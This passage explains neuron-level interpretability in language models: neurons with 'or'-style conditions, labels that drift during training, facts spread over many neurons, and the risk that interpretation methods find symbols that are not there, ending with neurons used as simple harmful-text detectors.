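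A neuron can have one label for its effect on the output and another for the inputs that activate it. For example, one neuron makes "John" a more likely output, but an automated description of when it activates doesn't mention John. It is better to treat such a neuron as a rule with an "or": if the text is about a certain password-cracking tool or the fourth Gospel, make "John" more likely.

Cammarata's examples show why the condition can be hard to write down. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then grew during training to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but no short definition covers the result. Another neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to voyages and steam engines, so the symbol it stands for depends on the threshold for counting it as "on". Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, conclude that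 a neuron's important firings have a small number of functions, and that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

Facts also pose a problem because each one usually depends on many neurons. A method that assigns each fact to one neuron would therefore miss most of the neurons involved, and changing only that neuron might not change the model's answer. However, Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons a fact depends on generally represent related concepts.

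Researchers can also easily find symbols that aren't there. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) points out that, without a principled way of encoding logic in a network, one can say that any network represents any knowledge. For example, someone could say that a unit above 0.5 means "insecure job", and nothing in the network would show that this was wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights. A neuron's label should therefore predict its behaviour on new text, and do so clearly better than labels that the same procedure gives to an untrained network.

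A neuron that passes can already serve as a one-condition rule, such as "flag this text if the neuron is active". In Part 2, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons in this way to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.
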